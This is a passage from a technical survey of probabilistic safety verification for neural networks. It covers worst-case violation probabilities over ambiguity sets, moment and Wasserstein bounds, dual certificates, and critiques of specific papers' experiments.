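A low surrogate loss on training samples does not prove that the chance constraint holds. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) addresses this by training on certified bounds, for systems with continuous random disturbances. It trains a network to act as a certificate, a function whose values along a trajectory give an upper bound on the probability of entering an unsafe region. The method divides the state space into pieces, bounds how far the certificate's conditions could fail on each piece, and uses the sum of these bounds as the training loss. If the loss reaches zero, the certificate is valid everywhere, with no sampling error. Another version uses scenario optimisation and gives a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence.

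The other remedy is to aim for a lower risk during training and test the result on fresh samples. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) applies this remedy to a multi-step decision problem in which the policy chooses a risky action with a trainable probability. Because the policy is random, the probability of a violating run changes smoothly with the policy's parameters, and one can estimate the gradient without differentiating the violation indicator.

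The permitted violation probability was 0.13, and training aimed for 0.123. After 168 million simulated runs, the last policy had a true violation probability of 0.12769 and the selected one 0.12601. Both were above the training target but within the permitted limit. A test of the selected policy on 602,267 fresh runs gave an estimate of 0.12617 and, by Hoeffding's inequality, an upper bound of 0.12792 with 97.5% confidence. The caution reduced performance. The selected policy earned an average reward of 4.295, compared with 4.510 for the best known policy that uses the full risk allowance.

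## Optimising the violation probability over input distributions

Most of the methods so far start from a fixed input distribution P. Pilipovsky and colleagues propose minimising p "for some input distribution", which can mean two things. If P is given, the smallest p is v(P). If P can be chosen, the smallest p is the lowest violation probability of any permitted distribution. Without restrictions on P, this is 0, because one can choose the distribution that always yields x = 0. Pilipovsky and colleagues probably mean a given distribution, since their method starts from one. Still, treating P as a variable leads to two useful problems, one for people who do not know the input distribution and one for people who can influence it.

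### The highest and the lowest violation probability

Suppose the inputs in the running example follow N(θ,1), where θ is a sensor offset between −0.5 and 0.5. The violation probability 1 − Φ(3 − θ) ranges from 0.00023 at θ = −0.5 to 0.0062 at θ = 0.5. An analyst who does not know the offset needs the highest v(P) over this ambiguity set, which is 0.0062, so the network meets p = 0.01 whatever the offset is. An operator who can adjust the sensor needs the lowest v(P), and can meet even p = 0.001 by setting the offset to −0.5.

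A rough search is good enough for the operator, because any method for a single distribution can then bound the violation probability of the chosen distribution, and the bound is valid even if the search missed a better choice. If that method is a sampling test, it needs fresh samples that were not used in the search. The analyst cannot rely on a rough search, because the true distribution may be one that the search missed. The operator's problem also needs limits on P, since a network that only receives x = 0 is safe but useless.

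*Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) uses both extremes to certify systems whose input distribution is partly unknown. If the highest failure probability is at most p, the system is safe, and if the lowest is above p, it is unsafe. Otherwise the available information is not enough to decide. This happens in the sensor example at p = 0.001, because the set contains both acceptable and unacceptable distributions. Only more information about θ can settle the question. More computation would help with a loose bound from branch and bound, but it would not help here.

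### Why everything depends on the limits on P

The violation probability is the average of an indicator that equals 1 for violating inputs and 0 for safe ones. It is therefore linear in P:

v(λP + (1 − λ)Q) = λ·v(P) + (1 − λ)·v(Q).

The mixture λP + (1 − λ)Q draws from P with probability λ and from Q otherwise, so its violation probability is the weighted average of theirs. If the sensor has offset 0 for 90% of the inputs and 0.5 for the rest, then v = 0.9 × 0.00135 + 0.1 × 0.0062 = 0.0018. A bound that holds for every distribution in a set therefore also holds for every mixture of them, so 0.0062 remains valid if the offset drifts between −0.5 and 0.5 during use. This is true for any network, because the network only determines which inputs count as violations.

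If P is unrestricted, it can put all its probability on a single violating input. The maximum of v(P) is therefore 1 if a violating input exists and 0 otherwise, which is the same result as worst-case verification. A guarantee between 0 and 1 requires limits on P.

The next table shows the effect of adding information in the running example. Here x = 3 counts as a violation, so that a distribution can reach the maximum instead of only approaching it. The fourth moment is the average of x⁴, which is 3 for N(0,1).

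| What the analyst knows about x | Highest v | Values of x in a worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 3 |
| Mean 0 | arbitrarily close to 1 | 3, and very rarely a huge negative value |
| Mean 0, range −5 to 5 | 0.625 | 3 and −5 |
| Mean 0, variance 1 | 0.1 | 3 and −1/3 |
| Mean 0, variance 1, fourth moment at most 3 | 0.030 | 3, 0.87 and −0.87 |
| The first four moments of N(0,1) | 0.024 | 3, 0.57 and −1.32 |
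| The distribution is N(0,1) | 0.00135 | all real numbers |

Even when four moments are correct, the highest v is about 18 times the value for the normal distribution. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) explain that very different distributions can share the same moments, so sets defined by moments always include implausible distributions. With enough data, one can instead use a set of distributions close to a reference distribution, for example in Wasserstein distance.

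Guarantees based on moments are much more conservative for tiny risks. Owhadi and colleagues cite 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as the limit for catastrophic events in aviation. To guarantee a violation probability of 10⁻⁹ per input from the mean and variance alone, the edge of the safe set must be about 31,600 standard deviations from the mean. Also knowing that the fourth moment is at most 3 reduces this to 211, and if the distribution is known to be normal, 6 are enough.

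### The moment problem and its certificate

The maximum of 0.1 for mean 0 and variance 1 has a short proof. Let x be 3 with probability 0.1 and −1/3 with probability 0.9. The mean is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 and the variance is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so the distribution belongs to the set, and its violation probability is 0.1. To show that no other member has a higher one, take

q(x) = ((x + 1/3)/(10/3))² = (9x² + 6x + 1)/100.

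This function is never negative, and it is at least 1 for every x ≥ 3. It therefore lies on or above the violation indicator everywhere, and the same is true of the averages:

v(P) ≤ E[q(x)] = (9 × 1 + 6 × 0 + 1)/100 = 0.1.

The function q is a dual certificate, and the argument is called weak duality. Any function that is never below the indicator and whose average follows from the known moments gives an upper bound for the whole set. The function x²/9 also qualifies, but it gives the weaker bound 0.111. The violation probability under any distribution in the set is a lower bound on the maximum. When an upper and a lower bound agree, both are optimal. The certificate also determines the worst-case distribution, because a distribution can reach 0.1 only if all its probability lies where q equals the indicator, at −1/3 and 3.

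In general, let m(x) be a list of functions whose averages u the analyst knows, such as x and x². The dual problem, as Kuhn and colleagues state it for moment sets, is to choose numbers λ₀ and λ that minimise

λ₀ + λᵀu, subject to λ₀ + λᵀm(x) ≥ 1(x violates) for every x.

The problem has a few unknowns but infinitely many inequalities. The coefficients of q also show how sensitive the bound is to the assumed averages. For example, if the average of x² is 1.2 instead of 1, the same q gives a bound of (10.8 + 1)/100 = 0.118.

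Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis*, solve the problem with a limit κ on the fourth moment. For mean 0, variance 1 and a threshold t that is large enough for the limit to matter, the maximum is

(κ − 1)/((t² − 1)² + κ − 1).

With κ = 3 and t = 3 this is 2/66 ≈ 0.030, and the certificate is (x² − 0.75)²/8.25². A limit above 8.11 would not help in the running example, because the earlier two-point distribution has a fourth moment of 8.11 and would still belong to the set. The formulas came from an AI-guided search, and a separate program checked the certificates in exact arithmetic, so rounding errors could not affect them.

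The new certificate has the same value at x and −x, so it also covers violations below −3. The network 3 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) therefore has the same maximum violation probability as the running example, 0.030. When only the mean and variance are fixed, its maximum is 1/9, compared with 1/10 for the running example.

This difference matters for networks with several inputs. *Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables* (2016) gives the maximum violation probability as 1/(1 + d²) when the mean and covariance are known and the unsafe region is convex. Here d is the distance from the mean to the region, in units that account for the covariance. The unsafe region of a ReLU network is often not convex. In the network just described, it lies on both sides of the mean at distance 3, and the formula would give 0.1, below the true maximum of 0.111.

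### Worst-case distributions with few points

The worst cases in the table use at most three values of x. *Convex Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2013) states that, in general, some discrete distribution gives the optimal value, and that the number of points it needs depends on the number of constraints. One constraint on an average requires at most two points. An analyst can therefore search over a few locations and weights instead of all distributions. A 2025 extension, *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains*, allows separate moment constraints for different parts of an input's range, but dependent inputs would need a different formulation.

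Owhadi and colleagues demonstrate the approach on a formula for the size of the hole a steel ball makes in a steel plate. Failure means the ball does not pierce the plate. The plate's thickness, the angle of impact and the speed are independent, with known ranges but unknown distributions. The average hole area is between 5.5 and 7.5 mm².

A standard inequality, which uses only how much each input can change the result, gives an upper bound of 66.4% on the failure probability. The best possible bound from the same information is 43.7%. A numerical search over distributions with at most two points per input used the full formula and gave 37.9%. In the worst case, the plate has its minimum thickness with probability 0.621 and its maximum thickness with probability 0.379. The angle is fixed at 0 and the speed at 2.289 km/s.

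This solution suggests which information is worth collecting. Reducing the maximum angle would not lower the bound, because the worst case does not use large angles, but controlling the thickness more tightly probably would. Owhadi and colleagues distinguish the theorem about two points from the figure of 37.9%, which comes from an algorithm with no proof of convergence. The search therefore shows only that the maximum is at least about 37.9%.

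### Functional Lagrangian multipliers

A certificate for a deep network is hard to find directly because the condition that q(x) ≥ 1 at every violating input involves all the layers at once. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) splits the condition by layer. It bounds the highest average of c(y) over an ambiguity set, where y is the network's output and c is any function. If c is 1 for unsafe outputs and 0 for safe ones, the average under a distribution P is v(P).

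They treat the distribution of the activations after each layer as a variable. It must equal the distribution that the layer produces from the previous one. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier is a number that acts as a price for breaking one equation. Here there is one equation for every possible activation vector, so the multiplier becomes a function of that vector. For a network without internal randomness, let Fₖ be the map from layer k to layer k + 1. The bound is then

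g(λ) = max over P of E[λ₁(F₀(x))] + Σ max over xₖ of [λₖ₊₁(Fₖ(xₖ)) − λₖ(xₖ)] + max over y of [c(y) − λ_K(y)],

where the sum runs over k from 1 to K − 1. Only the first term involves a distribution. Each of the others is a maximisation over vectors and involves at most one layer.

The paper proves that g(λ) is at least the true maximum for every choice of the functions λ. If we follow one input through the network and add up the expressions inside the maxima, every λ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only c(y) remains. Replacing each expression by its maximum cannot decrease the average.

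The theorem also shows that the bound is exact when λ_K = c and each earlier λₖ(x) is the value of c obtained by passing x through the rest of the network. But the first term of g(λ) is then the original problem, which is intractable in general, so in practice one uses simpler functions and accepts a looser bound.

In the running example, a single function λ of the input is enough:

highest v ≤ max over P of E[λ(x)] + max over x of [1(x ≥ 3) − λ(x)].

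Suppose the inputs lie in [−5, 5] and have mean 0 and variance 1. In the last row, they also satisfy E[exp(tx)] ≤ exp(t²/2) for every t, a condition known as sub-Gaussian tails.

| λ(x) | Information the bound uses | First term | Second term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x/8 | mean and range | 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| (9x² + 6x + 1)/100 | mean and variance | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
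| exp(3x − 9) | sub-Gaussian tails | at most 0.011 | 0 | 0.011 |

The moment certificate is thus a quadratic functional multiplier. Information about the input distribution helps only if it affects the multiplier's average, so Berrada and colleagues add an exponential term when they know something about the tails.

Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a simple form for each λₖ, such as a linear function with adjustable coefficients.
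2. Solve the separate maximisations, approximately if necessary, and compute the gradient of their sum with respect to the coefficients.
3. Change the coefficients to lower the sum, and repeat.
4. For the final coefficients, compute each maximum exactly or bound it from above.

Errors in steps 2 and 3 can only loosen the bound, because it is valid for any coefficients. The method requires bounded inputs and limits on every layer's activations, which it computes by bound propagation. Berrada and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees depend heavily on how tight these limits are.

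### What the experiments covered

Most of the experiments concern images unlike the training data, for which a classifier should have low confidence in every label. They therefore bound the average confidence instead of v(P). Markov's inequality can turn this into a bound on the probability of high confidence, though often a weak one. For example, if the average confidence is at most 0.3, the confidence exceeds 0.9 in at most a third of cases.

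The table gives certified lower limits on the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The last column shows the AUC under an actual attack, which the certified value cannot exceed.

| Network and perturbation size | Bound propagation | Functional Lagrangian | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
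| Bayesian network, 256 neurons, 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| Bayesian network, 256 neurons, 0.05 | 18.9% | 36.1% | 88.8% |
| LeNet with dropout, 0.01 | 0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
| VGG-64 with dropout, 0.001 | 0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |

In these four tests, the randomness comes from the network's weights or from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The ambiguity set consists of single perturbed images, so the analysis is still worst-case over the inputs.

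Only one experiment used a set of noise distributions. Each pixel of an image received independent noise of at most 0.04 with sub-Gaussian tails, and the network had 9,972 neurons. Bound propagation certified an AUC of 5.4%, linear multipliers 5.6% and multipliers with an exponential term 23.2%. The last figure is much higher but still below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the certificate does not show that the detector works.

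The improvement also probably has little to do with the assumption about tails. The paper uses a sub-Gaussian parameter of 0.1, but all noise with mean zero and size at most 0.04 satisfies the condition with a parameter of 0.04, so the assumption excluded nothing. A parameter of 0.04 might have given a better certificate. The gain more likely comes from the pixels' noise being independent, so that it partly cancels out.

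### An earlier dual bound and later work

In *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018) had already used duality to bound a violation probability. Their networks take an ordinary input x and a random vector z with independent standard normal components. The violation probability over z must be at most p for every x in a given box, so each x defines one distribution in the ambiguity set.

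They choose a second box for z and use ordinary Lagrange multipliers to derive a linear function of z that, for every permitted x, lies above the quantity to be kept negative. As in PROVEN, they compute a normal tail probability, in this case the probability that the linear function is positive, but they also add the probability that z falls outside its box. The sum is a valid bound for any multipliers and any box, so gradient descent can adjust both to tighten it.

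If z is the input of the running example and its box is [−5, 3], the linear function is 3(z − 3)/8. The theorem gives 0.0027, twice the true value, because it counts z > 3 both as a possible violation and as outside the box.

The experiment used a small network trained to complete curves that rise from 0 to 1. The method computed limits that the predictions stay within with probability at least 99%, for every target input in intervals of width 0.02. The limits rose along the curve as they should, but the paper does not compare them with sampled predictions, so it is unclear how tight they are.

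*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the same template of dual certificates for worst-case averages over distributions and for relaxations of the network. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) uses semidefinite programming to cover all distributions with a given mean and covariance.

*Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* instead passes bounds on the distributions, and on the dependence between them, through each layer. This gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability of a safe output that hold for every input distribution compatible with the initial bounds. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, and the method has not yet been implemented.

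### Searching a family of distributions

If the ambiguity set is a family of distributions with a parameter θ and density p_θ, gradient ascent can search for the worst member. The derivative of p_θ equals p_θ times the derivative of its logarithm, so

dv/dθ = E[1(x violates) · d log p_θ(x)/dθ].

The second factor is called the score, and for N(θ,1) it is x − θ. To estimate the gradient, a tester draws inputs from the current distribution, runs the network on them, and averages the scores, counting those of safe inputs as zero. This requires no derivatives of the network. The violation indicator is flat, which is a problem in training but not here, because θ changes the probability of each input and not the network's output for it.

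In the running example, the gradient at θ = 0 is φ(3) = 0.0044, where φ is the standard normal density. The gradient is positive for every θ, so the search increases θ until it reaches the limit θ = 0.5, where v = 0.0062.

Rare violations make the estimated gradient noisy, because only violating inputs contribute to it. With 1,000 draws at θ = 0, about a quarter of estimates are zero, and their standard deviation is 86% of the true gradient. Estimating the gradient with a relative error of 10% requires about 74,000 draws, as does estimating v, and each step of the search requires a new gradient estimate. Importance sampling from N(3,1) would reduce the number of draws per gradient estimate to about 310.

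A search with exact gradients can still stop at a local maximum that is not the highest, because v is linear in P but not in θ. The network from the discussion of multilevel splitting violates its property below −6 and above 4.3. If θ ranges from −3 to 3, a search that starts at θ = −2 moves left and stops at −3, where v = 0.00135. The highest value is 0.097, at θ = 3.

The choice of family can also make the risk look smaller than it is. In the running example, the highest v is 0.0062 among normal distributions with variance 1 and a mean between −0.5 and 0.5, but 1/(1 + 2.5²) = 0.138 among all distributions with the same limits on mean and variance.

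### From a search result to a guarantee

The violation probability v(P) of any distribution P found by search is a lower bound on the highest violation probability over the allowed set. An upper bound requires a dual certificate or a relaxation that covers every distribution in the set.

For shifted normal distributions such a bound is available. If v₀ is the violation probability under N(0,1), the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, implies for any network with one input that

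v(N(θ,1)) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(v₀) + |θ|).

In the running example this gives Φ(−3 + 0.5) = 0.0062 for |θ| ≤ 0.5, which is the exact maximum. For the network on which the search stopped at 0.00135, v₀ is 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ and the bound for |θ| ≤ 3 is 0.097. A tester who saw the large gap between 0.00135 and 0.097 would know that the search may have failed. The bound is guaranteed only if it is computed from a guaranteed upper bound on v₀, which an algorithm such as PV can provide.

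The guarantee is only as reliable as the justification for the ambiguity set. If the analyst assumes a variance of 1 but the true variance is 4, the violation probability in the running example can reach 4/(4 + 9) = 0.31, about three times the certified 0.1. Berrada and colleagues warn that a poor model of the uncertainty can lead people to overestimate a system's reliability, with potentially catastrophic consequences. If the analyst estimates the moments from data, the bound holds only with the confidence of those estimates.

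The tails need more care than with a single known distribution. The interval [−5, 5] contains almost all the probability of N(0,1), but other distributions with mean 0 and variance 1 can have as much as 1/25 = 0.04 outside it. If the analyst has checked the certificate q only inside the interval, the guaranteed upper bound on the violation probability is 0.1 + 0.04 = 0.14.

The problem is linear in P, but the network is not convex, and the analyst still has to show that the certificate is at least 1 at every violating input, which is a worst-case verification problem. Enclosing the network between linear functions makes this easier but weakens the guarantee. On [−5, 5], the linear lower bound (1 − x)/2 cannot rule out violations for any x above 1. The best bound from a certificate that covers all these inputs is 1/(1 + 1²) = 0.5, or 0.54 with the tails. Splitting the interval at x = 0 makes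 the linear bounds exact and restores the guarantee of 0.14.

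## Bounds that cover a whole set of input distributions

An ambiguity set should reflect what the analyst knows about the inputs. This may be a mean and a covariance matrix, a model that should be roughly right, or a separate test report for each sensor with no information about how the sensors' errors are related. Each case requires a different calculation, and the resulting bounds can differ by a factor of more than 40 for the same network and the same suspected error in P.

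### Known mean and covariance

One way to cover every distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ is to find a region that contains most of the probability under all of them. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, use an ellipsoid. Let n be the number of inputs. The quantity (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) is the squared distance of x from the mean, in units that account for the covariance, and its average is always n. It therefore exceeds n/p with probability at most p, so the ellipsoid

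(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ n/p

contains the input with probability at least 1 − p. If every input in the ellipsoid gives a safe output, then v ≤ p for the whole ambiguity set.

In the running example with mean 0 and variance 1, the ellipsoid is the interval |x| ≤ 1/√p. It stays within the safe inputs as long as 1/√p ≤ 3, so the smallest allowed p is 1/9 ≈ 0.111. This bound is slightly above the true maximum of 0.1.

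The gap widens as the number of network inputs, n, grows. Suppose the violating inputs lie beyond a flat boundary at distance d from the mean. The true maximum risk is 1/(1 + d²) for any n, but the ellipsoid gives a bound of n/d². With 784 network inputs, the ellipsoid bound guarantees a risk of at most 0.01 only if d ≥ 280, although d ≥ 9.95 is actually enough.

It remains to verify the network on the ellipsoid. Fazlyab and colleagues replace each ReLU with quadratic constraints. The equation y = ReLU(t) holds exactly when y ≥ t, y ≥ 0 and y(t − y) = 0. For two neurons there is a further constraint,

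(y₂ − y₁)² ≤ (y₂ − y₁)(t₂ − t₁),

because ReLU never falls and never rises faster than its input. The method then looks for weights with which these constraints add up to a proof of safety. In the running example, with y = ReLU(x), the proof is one identity:

(9 − x²)/6 + y(x − y)/3 + (y − 3) = −[(x − y)² + (y − 3)²]/6.

The right side is never positive. On the left, 9 − x² is at least 0 inside the interval, and y(x − y) is 0 for a ReLU. So y − 3 ≤ 0, and the output 3 − y is safe.

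A quadratic expression is never positive exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The weights enter this matrix linearly, so finding them means solving a semidefinite programme, a convex optimisation problem with a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix. If no suitable weights exist, the network may still be safe, because the constraints also allow some values that the network cannot produce.

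Fazlyab and colleagues tested random networks with two inputs and 10 to 50 hidden neurons, enclosing the output in an ellipse with probability at least 95%. Because the inputs were normally distributed, they used the smaller ellipsoid for normal distributions, which has a squared radius of 5.99. Covering all distributions with the same moments would have required a squared radius of 40. The experiments therefore do not show how tight the method is when only the moments are known.

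### Worst-case CVaR

Kishida keeps the quadratic constraints but drops the requirement that a whole region of inputs be safe. Let L(x) be a loss that is positive exactly when x violates the property. The main theorem has two conditions:

- The constraints prove that L(x) ≤ r(x) for every x, where r is a quadratic function.
- The CVaR of r(x) at level ε is at most 0 for every distribution with the given mean and covariance.

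A larger loss cannot have a smaller CVaR, so the CVaR of L is also at most 0 and v ≤ ε for the whole set. The worst-case CVaR of r is the smallest value of

β + E[N(x)]/ε,

where β is a number and N is a quadratic function that is at least 0 and at least r(x) − β everywhere. The average of N depends only on the mean and covariance, so this is another semidefinite programme.

For the running example at ε = 0.1, we can take r(x) = (3x² + 2x − 33)/20, which is at least ReLU(x) − 3 for every x. With β = −5/3, r(x) − β = 0.15(x + 1/3)², which is never negative, so it can serve as N. Its average is 0.15 × (1 + 1/9) = 1/6 under every distribution in the set. The worst-case CVaR is therefore at most −5/3 + (1/6)/0.1 = 0, which proves v ≤ 0.1.

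This is the exact maximum, whereas CVaR overestimated v for a normal input. The violating inputs in the worst-case distribution lie exactly on the boundary, so there is no excess beyond 3 to count.

Kishida also proves a lemma that connects this approach with the ellipsoid. If r must have the form (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) − k, then the smallest permitted k is n/ε, as in Chebyshev's inequality, because a nonnegative quantity with mean n can average at most n/ε over its worst fraction ε. With this restriction, worst-case CVaR also gives 1/9 in the running example. Allowing an asymmetric r, which is negative between −3.67 and 3, improves this to 0.1.

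In a control experiment with two inputs and three hidden neurons, the two methods produced identical ellipses, as the lemma implies. At ε = 0.1, the input ellipse was a disc of radius 2.24. Inputs spread uniformly over a disc of radius 1 have the same covariance, so the set is much larger than necessary for them.

The matrices have one row for each input and hidden neuron, plus one more. Kishida's largest network needs 97 rows, and an ACAS Xu network needs 306. The ACAS Xu network's 300 hidden neurons also form 44,850 pairs, each with its own weight if all pair constraints are used. Such programmes can soon run out of memory, as happened in Wang and Tsiotras's image tests.

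### A certificate for handwritten digits

Kishida's largest experiment used a classifier for 8 × 8-pixel images, with 64 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. The aim was to show that images with the mean and covariance of the digit 6 keep the label 6, at ε = 0.2. Samples from six distributions with this mean and covariance gave the following margins (the score for 6 minus the highest other score).

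| Distribution | Average margin | Correct | Average margin in the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.105 | 100% | 6.450 |
| Normal | 7.116 | 100% | 4.280 |
| Power law | 7.637 | 97.3% | 3.941 |
| Lognormal | 7.424 | 98.6% | 3.869 |
| Weibull | 7.324 | 98.5% | 3.834 |
| Student's t | 5.841 | 94.3% | −0.092 |

The certificate is meant to cover every distribution with these moments, yet the worst 20% of cases under Student's t have a negative average margin. Even without sampling error, this need not contradict the certificate, because Kishida's condition treats each rival digit separately. The condition can hold for every rival while the overall margin averages below zero in the worst 20% of cases. Suppose each of two rivals beats the 6 by one point in 10% of cases, never in the same case, and otherwise loses by one point. For either rival alone, the worst 20% average zero, so both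 pass. But one of the two wins in 20% of cases, and the overall margin in those cases is −1.

Even correct certificates for all nine rivals at ε = 0.2 would guarantee little, because the nine risk bounds add up to 1.8. Limiting the total risk to 0.2 requires ε ≈ 0.022 for each rival.

The classification condition also has the wrong sign. As printed, it requires the CVaR of f₆ − fᵢ to be at most 0, which means that the digit 6 scores lower than the other digits. The loss should be fᵢ − f₆. The matrix meant to encode the condition is also wrong. It represents a sum of products (f₆ − fᵢ)(f₆ − fⱼ) with non-negative weights, and requires the CVaR of this sum to be at most 0. The products are all positive both when 6 scores higher than every other digit and when it scores lower than all of them, so reversing the sign would not repair the condition.

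The formula appears to come from *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019), which uses such products to describe sets of inputs. For safe outputs, the paper uses a separate linear condition for each rival, which avoids the problem.

Kishida found a matrix that satisfies the inequality for the network and then checked it against the moments of the images, but did not report whether the check succeeded. The paper also omits the sample size and the degrees of freedom of the Student's t distribution, whose variance is not finite with two or fewer degrees of freedom. All six sampled distributions in the table met a risk level of 0.2, but this is not evidence about a whole ambiguity set.

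### Distributions close to a nominal one

If the analyst has a model of the input distribution, the ambiguity set can contain every distribution within a certain distance of that model. A common choice is the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance probability mass can move to turn one distribution into the other.

Take N(0,1) as the nominal distribution in the running example, and a radius of 0.01. To raise v as much as possible, one moves the inputs that are cheapest to turn into violations, which are those just below 3. Moving all the probability between 2.1 and 3 up to 3 uses the whole budget:

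∫ (3 − x)φ(x) dx from 2.1 to 3 ≈ 0.010.

The maximum violation probability is therefore 1 − Φ(2.1) = 0.018, about 13 times the nominal value of 0.00135. The dual certificate is 0 up to x = 2.1, rises linearly to 1 at x = 3 and stays at 1. Its average under N(0,1) is 0.0068. Its slope is at most 1/0.9, so moving the distribution by 0.01 can raise the average by at most 0.0111. Adding this to 0.0068 again gives 0.018.

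A simpler bound, of the same form as the earlier one for output distributions, avoids the integral. For any distance a > 0, at most 0.01/a of the probability can move farther than a. Every other input that ends up above 3 must have started above 3 − a. Hence

v(Q) ≤ P(x > 3 − a) + 0.01/a.

The best choice is a ≈ 0.64, which gives 0.025.

The same argument works for any network. The first term becomes the probability, under the nominal distribution, that an input lies within distance a of a violation. If the network has Lipschitz constant K, meaning that its output changes by at most K per unit of input, all such inputs satisfy f(x) ≤ Ka, so any method for a single distribution can bound their probability. Overestimating K by a factor of two has the same effect as doubling the radius.

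*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) proves a bound of this form for systems that evolve over time. The method uses sampled trajectories to learn sets that should contain future ones, allowing for a perturbation of up to R in each trajectory. Suppose that, under the nominal distribution, the probability that such a perturbation can move a new trajectory outside the sets is at most ε. Then, under any distribution within distance w of the nominal one, a new trajectory leaves the sets with probability at most ε + w/R.

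In Pantazis and Chong's test, the initial states and disturbances had slightly shifted means and about 5% more spread than in training, and w was 0.0243. To keep w/R below 0.05, R must be at least 0.49, so the sets must be large enough to absorb perturbations of that size. The observed exit rate was below the bound for all three set shapes. They warn that w/R can become large when the distributions differ substantially.

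### Limiting the largest movement

The ∞-Wasserstein distance limits how far any of the probability moves, instead of the average. The term w/R then disappears. Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, prove that, for a radius β,

highest v ≤ P(f(x) ≤ Kβ).

The proof pairs each input under Q with an input under P at most β away. If the input under Q violates the property, the output for its pair under P is at most Kβ. In the running example with β = 0.01, the bound is P(x ≥ 2.99) = 0.0014, only slightly more than the nominal value.

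Cherenson and colleagues use this result in a safety filter, which lets a fast controller drive a vehicle for as long as possible and then switches to a cautious backup. At every time step, the filter does the following:

1. It considers several future switching times and simulates 1,000 runs for each, with noise from the nominal distribution.
2. It counts the runs whose safety margin is at most Kβ.
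3. It computes a Clopper–Pearson limit from each count, with a correction for the number of switching times.
4. It chooses the latest switching time for which this limit is low enough.

With the method, a simulated vehicle that had to avoid two obstacles was safe in 24 of 25 runs, compared with 7 of 25 for the best of four alternatives. For two of the alternatives, runs in which the solver found no solution were counted as unsafe. Each step of the method took about 0.02 seconds. In a separate series of runs, raising β from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the average time to the goal from 7.5 to 10.1 seconds, while the number of safe runs rose only from 23 to 24.

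For a simulated racing car whose noise model did not match the true noise, the filter raised the share of half laps completed safely from 76% to 92% and reduced average speed by about 2%. This is good practical evidence but not a proof, because Cherenson and colleagues set the Lipschitz constant using recorded laps and did not verify the backup controller. The theorem also covers only one decision at a time, so the risk of a false certificate accumulates over a run.

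### Learning the set from data

Cherenson and colleagues assume that the radius is known, and suggest treating it as a tuning parameter otherwise, so a guarantee about the true distribution depends on an untested number. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) states the condition that a radius learned from data must meet, which is that the true distribution lies within that radius of the centre with probability at least 1 − δ over the random data. The worst-case average loss over the ball is then an upper limit on the true average loss with the same confidence. The centre can come from any predictive model, however poor, as long as the model's error can be bounded.

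Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues (2026), in *Learn-To-Propagate*, construct such a set for robot motion planning:

1. Draw a box around a first batch of samples and divide it into a few cells.
2. Count how many samples from a second batch fall into each cell, and place each cell's share of the probability at its midpoint. This is the centre of the set.
3. Compute Clopper–Pearson limits for the probability of each cell. The radius is an upper limit on how far a distribution that respects them can be from the centre.
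4. Bound the probability outside the box separately and add it to the risk.

The worst case is quick to compute because the centre consists of a few points. The algorithm sorts the points by their distance from the unsafe region and moves the nearest ones into it until the budget runs out, as in the running example. To follow the set through one step of the robot's motion, the algorithm applies the motion to each point and multiplies the radius by the motion's Lipschitz constant.

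This multiplication can make the set useless. One of the five test systems is a tractor with a trailer, whose motion model includes a neural network. Its Lipschitz constant is 1.21 and a plan takes about 90 steps, so the radius could grow by a factor of 1.21⁹⁰, or about 28 million. The planner therefore simulates fresh samples at selected points and learns a new, smaller set there. It found a plan in every trial on all five systems, but found none when this step was removed and the total number of search iterations stayed the same. In 5,000 simulations of each resulting plan, no state was unsafe.

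If future inputs follow the same distribution as the data, a direct sampling test needs far fewer samples than learning a Wasserstein set. Confirming p = 0.01 in the running example requires a 1-Wasserstein radius of at most 0.0037. Reducing the average distance between the sample and the true distribution to that size takes about 120,000 draws from N(0,1), while the earlier Clopper–Pearson test needed 6,905. The gap grows with the number of inputs. For three or more inputs, the distance shrinks roughly as N^(−1/n) for N samples and n inputs, so halving it for five inputs takes 32 times as many samples. A Wasserstein set is useful when the distribution may change after data collection, or when a planner has to examine thousands of options without new simulations for each.

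### Known marginals, unknown dependence

Testing each sensor separately gives the marginal distributions of the inputs but does not show how the inputs vary together. Suppose two inputs each exceed a limit with probability 0.05. The probability that both exceed it is 0.0025 if they are independent, but can be anything from 0 to 0.05 if their dependence is unknown.

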